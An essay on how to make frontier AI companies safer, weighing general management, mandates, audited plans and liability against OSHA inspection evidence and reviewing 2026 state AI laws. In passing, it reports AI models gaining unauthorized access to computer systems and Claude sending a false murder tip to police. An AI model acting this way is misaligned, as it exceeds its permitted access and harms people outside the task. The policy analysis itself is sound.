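Incident counts are especially unreliable evidence because they depend on how thoroughly a company searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three cases of unauthorized access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. If one company has 10 incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 40 and finds 10%, the safer company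 will report eight incidents and the other will report four.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would help compare companies only if investigators also visited the ones that report nothing. Until then, we can't conclude from the 2026 incidents that Anthropic or OpenAI is less safe than xAI or DeepSeek. The time a company takes to find problems is a somewhat better sign of competence than the number it reports, but it leaves out the problems the company never finds.

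This reply works well against the incidents and fairly well against Texas City, but it leaves two objections unanswered. The first is that frontier developers are an unusual group. Suppose that a firm's safety is the sum of its ability and its willingness, which are unrelated and vary equally across firms in general. Ability then explains half of the differences in safety. But every frontier developer has already shown that it can build an advanced AI model, so ability may vary much less among them. If its variance is only a quarter as large, ability explains just 20% of the differences in safety. The one-factor view could therefore be mostly wrong about frontier developers even if it is right about banks that use their chatbots.

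Correlations also don't show a change that affects every company equally. If four leading developers weaken the same pledge by the same amount, their ranking and every correlation stay the same, though all four have become less willing to stop. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel noted that other companies, like BP, used injury rates to judge the risk of explosions. Comparing BP with those companies would not have revealed the mistake.

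## What the answer means for choosing interventions

A government that wants safer AI companies could try to improve their general management, as consultants did for textile mills in India. It could require every company to set up a system for managing risk and have an auditor check it. It could mandate particular controls, such as testing before release. Or it could change what companies stand to lose, by making them pay for the harm they cause or buy insurance against it. The one-factor and separable views predict different results for each.

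| Intervention | If the one-factor view is right | If the separable view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better general management | Every control improves | Only the controls that managers already care about improve |
| A required, audited management system | It works at well-run firms and turns into paperwork at the others | It works for the risks that a firm chooses to take seriously |
| A mandated control | Every firm has it, but it works only at well-run firms | It works wherever a firm gives it enough money and authority |
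| Liability or insurance | Well-run firms become safer, while badly run ones pay up or leave the market | Firms add whichever controls save them the most money |

Neither view predicts that a mandate will improve controls it doesn't mention. If mandates do improve those controls, something other than general management must link a firm's controls, and mandates are more valuable than they seem.

### One big improvement or ten small ones

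Suppose a company has ten safety controls, nine at level 5 and one at level 2. For the same money, a government can run a general program that raises every control by 0.4 or enforce a mandate that raises one control by 1.5.

| | Total of all ten | Lowest control |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 47 | 2 |
| After the general program | 51 | 2.4 |
| After a mandate for the weakest control | 48.5 | 3.5 |
| After a mandate for any other control | 48.5 | 2 |

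If each control prevents its own kind of harm and the harms add up, the total harm prevented is what matters, and the general program is much better. This is roughly true of everyday problems such as biased decisions, privacy leaks and bad advice, where fixing one does some good even if the others remain.

If one missing control is enough for disaster, the level of the weakest control matters, and a mandate for that control is much better. Model theft is a plausible case, because thieves who have a copy can run it without the company's monitoring, however good that monitoring is.

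But the government has to pick the right control. If it picks at random, it has a one in ten chance of hitting the weakest, and the lowest level rises by only 0.15 on average. It needs a better than 27% chance of picking correctly (0.4/1.5) for the mandate to raise the lowest level more than the program does on average. The mandate's advantage also depends on the company having just one weak control. If a second control were at 2.3, the best mandate would raise the lowest level only to 2.3, while the program would raise it to 2.4.

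In other catastrophes, the controls are layers of defense, and disaster strikes only if all of them fail. Suppose that each unit of improvement halves a control's chance of failing, and that the failures are independent. The general program then divides the chance of disaster by 2⁴, or 16, while the mandate divides it by about 2.8. So a terrible worst case justifies a mandate over a general program only if there is also a single point of failure.

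The 0.4 figure is suspect because it may treat a factor loading as a causal effect. A loading describes how controls vary among firms as they are now, which may be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a firm. An analyst might mistakenly multiply the program's effect on management quality, half a standard deviation, by each control's loading of 0.8 and conclude that each control should rise by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 standard deviations. In the invented example of hospital suppliers and game makers, testing has a loading of 0.8, but better management does nothing for testing, so the right figure would be zero.

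If only the total matters, the program beats the mandate if it raises each control by more than 0.15, so it doesn't need the full 0.4. But the mandate might also raise the other nine controls. If it raised each of them by 0.28, less than a fifth of its effect on the required one, its total would equal the program's at 0.4 per control.

### Do inspections fix more than they cite?

The best evidence on such spillovers comes from workplace safety. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, studied what happens after inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) penalize a factory. Its managers might fix only the hazards that the inspectors cited, try harder to comply with all of OSHA's rules, or be shocked into paying more attention to safety in general, including hazards that no rule covers.

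To distinguish these possibilities, Mendeloff and Gray linked inspection records to confidential injury data from American manufacturers for 1992–1998. They sorted the injuries into eight types, including five that OSHA's rules could do more to prevent than the other three. For example, OSHA has many rules about machine guards but no formal ones about lifting. The table shows the estimated effects at plants with fewer than 250 workers.

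| Type of injury | Related to OSHA's rules? | Change over four years after a penalty | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck by an object | Yes | −2.4% | No |
| Caught in equipment or objects | Yes | −2.8% | No |
| Fall to a lower level | Yes | 0.0% | No |
| Eye abrasion | Yes | −3.6% | Borderline |
| Exposure to harmful substances | Yes | −4.0% | Borderline |
| *All five related types* | | −7.2% | Borderline |
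| Exertion, such as lifting | No | −10.4% | Yes |
| Striking against an object | Less so | −6.4% | Yes |
| Fall on the same level | Less so | −1.2% | No |
| *All three other types* | | −11.2% | Yes |

Injuries that the rules barely address fell too, which fits the idea that penalties attract managers' attention to safety in general. The results for particular citations point the same way. After inspectors cited a plant for breaking the general rule on protective equipment, eye abrasions fell by about a quarter over four years, as one would expect. But exertion injuries also fell by nearly 30%, and goggles don't prevent back strain. (That second result was only borderline significant.)

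Penalties probably don't work better on hazards outside the rules, although the table seems to show that they do. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The calculation also used the logarithm of one plus the number of injuries, which makes percentage changes look too small for injuries that are rare at a plant. That would explain why the five related types fell by 7.2% together when none fell by more than 4.0% individually. Exertion accounts for about half of all injuries, so the formula shrinks its effect the least.

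Some of the fall in exertion injuries may also come from how injuries were counted. The study counted injuries that kept someone away from work, and an employer can lower this count by giving an injured worker lighter duties, which is easier with a sore back than with a crushed hand. Mendeloff and Gray found some signs that employers did this but could not tell whether it affected their results. Their earlier research found that penalties reduced the combined number of injuries leading to time away from work or lighter duties, so the overall benefit appears to be real.

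*What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns et al., 2010), a follow-up study, again found that citations for protective equipment prevented the most injuries. It also found that some inspections led managers to do more than the rules required.

Neither view, in its simple form, predicts these spillovers. The results fit better with a shared factor specific to safety, such as commitment. If an inspection makes managers care more about injuries, they may act on several hazards at once.

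The same may not be true of large organizations. Mendeloff and Gray found no significant effect of penalties on any type of injury at plants with 250 or more workers. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) found that penalties reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year for two years at workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, but found no effect at smaller or larger ones. A large company may already employ safety specialists who know about the hazards, or the penalty may be too small for its senior managers to notice. Most frontier developers have far more than 250 employees.

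At the larger plants, citations for protective equipment seemed to reduce two specific types of injury. But Mendeloff and Gray examined 40 combinations of violation and injury and reported four significant effects at those plants, two of which were increases. Chance alone would produce about four at the 10% level.

The average benefit of an inspection is probably modest. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on sales, employment or survival. The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the random draw, so they had to choose the comparison group by matching. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study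 therefore rates its causal evidence as moderate.

The same researchers later ran a stricter test, described in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded it. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and this time the researchers had data on both the workplaces chosen and those not chosen, 13,251 in all. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Among the workplaces that OSHA actually inspected, the reduction was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At $3,400 per inspection, that is about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which seems like good value, but an average effect this small doesn't leave much room for large spillovers.

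### Specific hazards and general programs

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions, from exercise classes to new laws. Engineering controls, such as installing barriers or removing a hazard, worked best, especially when they protected workers without anyone having to decide to use them. Combinations of measures also worked well if they included engineering controls. Regulation and enforcement helped, but less than engineering controls. Efforts to improve communication about safety had modest effects, and general safety training was ineffective on its own.

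The less effective programs often tried to prevent all injuries by one route, such as training, without dealing with particular hazards. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve ten controls at once. However, safety training is not the same as good management, and the review also found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or a whole organization work better than measures aimed at individual workers. Together, these findings suggest that organizations prevent the most accidents when they act on a specific danger.

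The same principle probably applies to AI. In the 2026 tests where Claude models broke into real computer systems, cutting the internet connection would have protected those systems whatever the models believed. But for many AI risks, nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of a machine guard.

There is less evidence about improving management itself. Lean manufacturing had little measurable effect on safety at Nike's suppliers, and injuries fell only slightly at California companies that adopted a quality standard. Given this evidence, a public program of management consulting would be hard to justify for frontier developers, which can already afford consultants. It might make more sense for small firms that use AI, because they are more likely to lack the basic routines that any control depends on.

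### Requiring a plan

Management-based regulation, as Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call it in a 2003 article of that name, falls between general consulting and specific mandates. A government can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when its actions have results. A rule about actions might require a particular filter on a smokestack, and a rule about results might limit the smoke. Under management-based regulation, the government intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Food processors and chemical plants already work under such rules.

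Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is most useful when firms differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and when results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Developers build different systems and change them every few months, and regulators can't measure safety by waiting for catastrophes to happen. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on similar grounds, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

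A firm may write a safety plan that satisfies the inspector but changes nothing, because it knows more about its own risks than the regulator does and doesn't bear all the losses from an accident. If results are hard to measure, the regulator will struggle to notice this. The Danish workplaces with strong safety procedures and little practical prevention may be examples.

The one-factor and separable views imply different remedies. If firms produce empty plans because they are badly run, they need help, and heavier fines will mostly lead them to write longer plans. If they produce empty plans because they don't want to spend the money, help is wasted and the regulator should press harder. The factory experiment in Bangladesh suggests both can be true, since pressure from buyers improved safety only where management was already fairly good.

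Audits are supposed to expose empty plans, but Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to judge how well audits and certification prevent accidents. Later studies of certified workplaces have produced conflicting results on this question.

### Making harm expensive

Liability does not require the government to know which control is weakest. A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to find its own weak spots, and it usually knows more about them than a legislature does. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts.

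Strict liability addresses willingness directly. In the earlier plant manager example, it would make the company bear all the accident losses instead of a third of them. The company would still need a way to reward prevention it can't observe, so liability works better on owners than on the employees who do the work.

Liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, but could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, and the developer's expected share is $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a control that eliminated the risk, although society would gain $8 billion a year on net. Better management might make the company's calculation more accurate, but it wouldn't give the company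 a financial reason to adopt the control.

Compulsory insurance could make up some of the difference if insurers were willing to cover such losses and charged safer companies less. Workplace insurers often base premiums on a firm's past claims, a practice called experience rating, but the evidence on it is mixed. A review summarized in ISHN's *OSHA citations, penalties reduce workplace injuries* (2015) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries, strong evidence that actual penalties do, and only limited or mixed evidence that the threat of inspection alone does. Dyreborg and colleagues did not find the same benefit from economic incentives.

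Experience rating would be of little use for AI catastrophes, because an insurer can't adjust a premium to claims that have never happened. It would have to choose which of the developer's controls to inspect. An insurer that believed the one-factor view might check three and infer the rest. If it were wrong, it would give discounts to companies with serious weaknesses in the controls it hadn't checked.

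Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, might discourage developers from releasing open-source models, and might lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer can't monitor what people do with a model that anyone can download, but could still be liable.

### What current laws require

Most of the main instruments in force or on the way are forms of management-based regulation.

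| Instrument | Main kind of intervention | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required management system, with some specific mandates | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed; begins January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
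| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Management system for the most capable models | Published in 2025; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system that outside auditors can certify | Published in 2023; voluntary |
| Liability bills in Congress | Incentives | Proposals |

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The law requires a company to address all ten topics but lets it decide how demanding to be on each. This is more like the small push on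 every control in the earlier example than the large push on one.

The law also has some specific mandates, such as requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Specific mandates cover only what their drafters thought of. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted. Kahn reports that after Anthropic disclosed the tip, the White House ordered frontier companies to immediately reveal any similar incidents they knew of.

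New York's law is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could add specific mandates as it learns which controls are weakest.

Illinois has gone furthest in trying to prevent companies from complying only on paper. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. Of the requirements in the three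 state laws, this one comes closest to measuring management. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works.

That may be too optimistic. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which largely lets developers set their own standards, so a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even without a financial stake in the developer. Still, a good audit would help identify a developer's weakest control, which a government needs to know to choose a mandate well. The developer must send the state a copy of the audit report, but with redactions.

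The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million in California, and in Illinois and New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just qualifies, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. If OSHA's penalties had no visible effect on plants with 250 workers, these fines may do little to hold the attention of a frontier developer's executives. Bad publicity after a failed audit could matter more.

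The EU's code and ISO/IEC 42001 depend more on companies choosing to adopt them. The EU's AI Act is binding, but a developer can either sign the code to help show that it complies or comply in another way. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organization that builds or uses AI, including the banks and retailers that the state laws don't cover. Its certificates will probably attract firms that are already careful, as workplace safety certificates do, so customers can't assume that the certificate made a firm safer.

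Congress was considering stronger incentives in the fall of 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

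A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care usually requires a court to decide whether a company took reasonable precautions, so the court would have to examine particular controls after something had gone wrong. To block a model before release, officials would need to be able to tell whether the model itself was dangerous, but they would not need to know which of the company's controls was weakest. If the draft overrode Illinois's audits without replacing them, officials would lose one of the few independent sources of information about how the company works.
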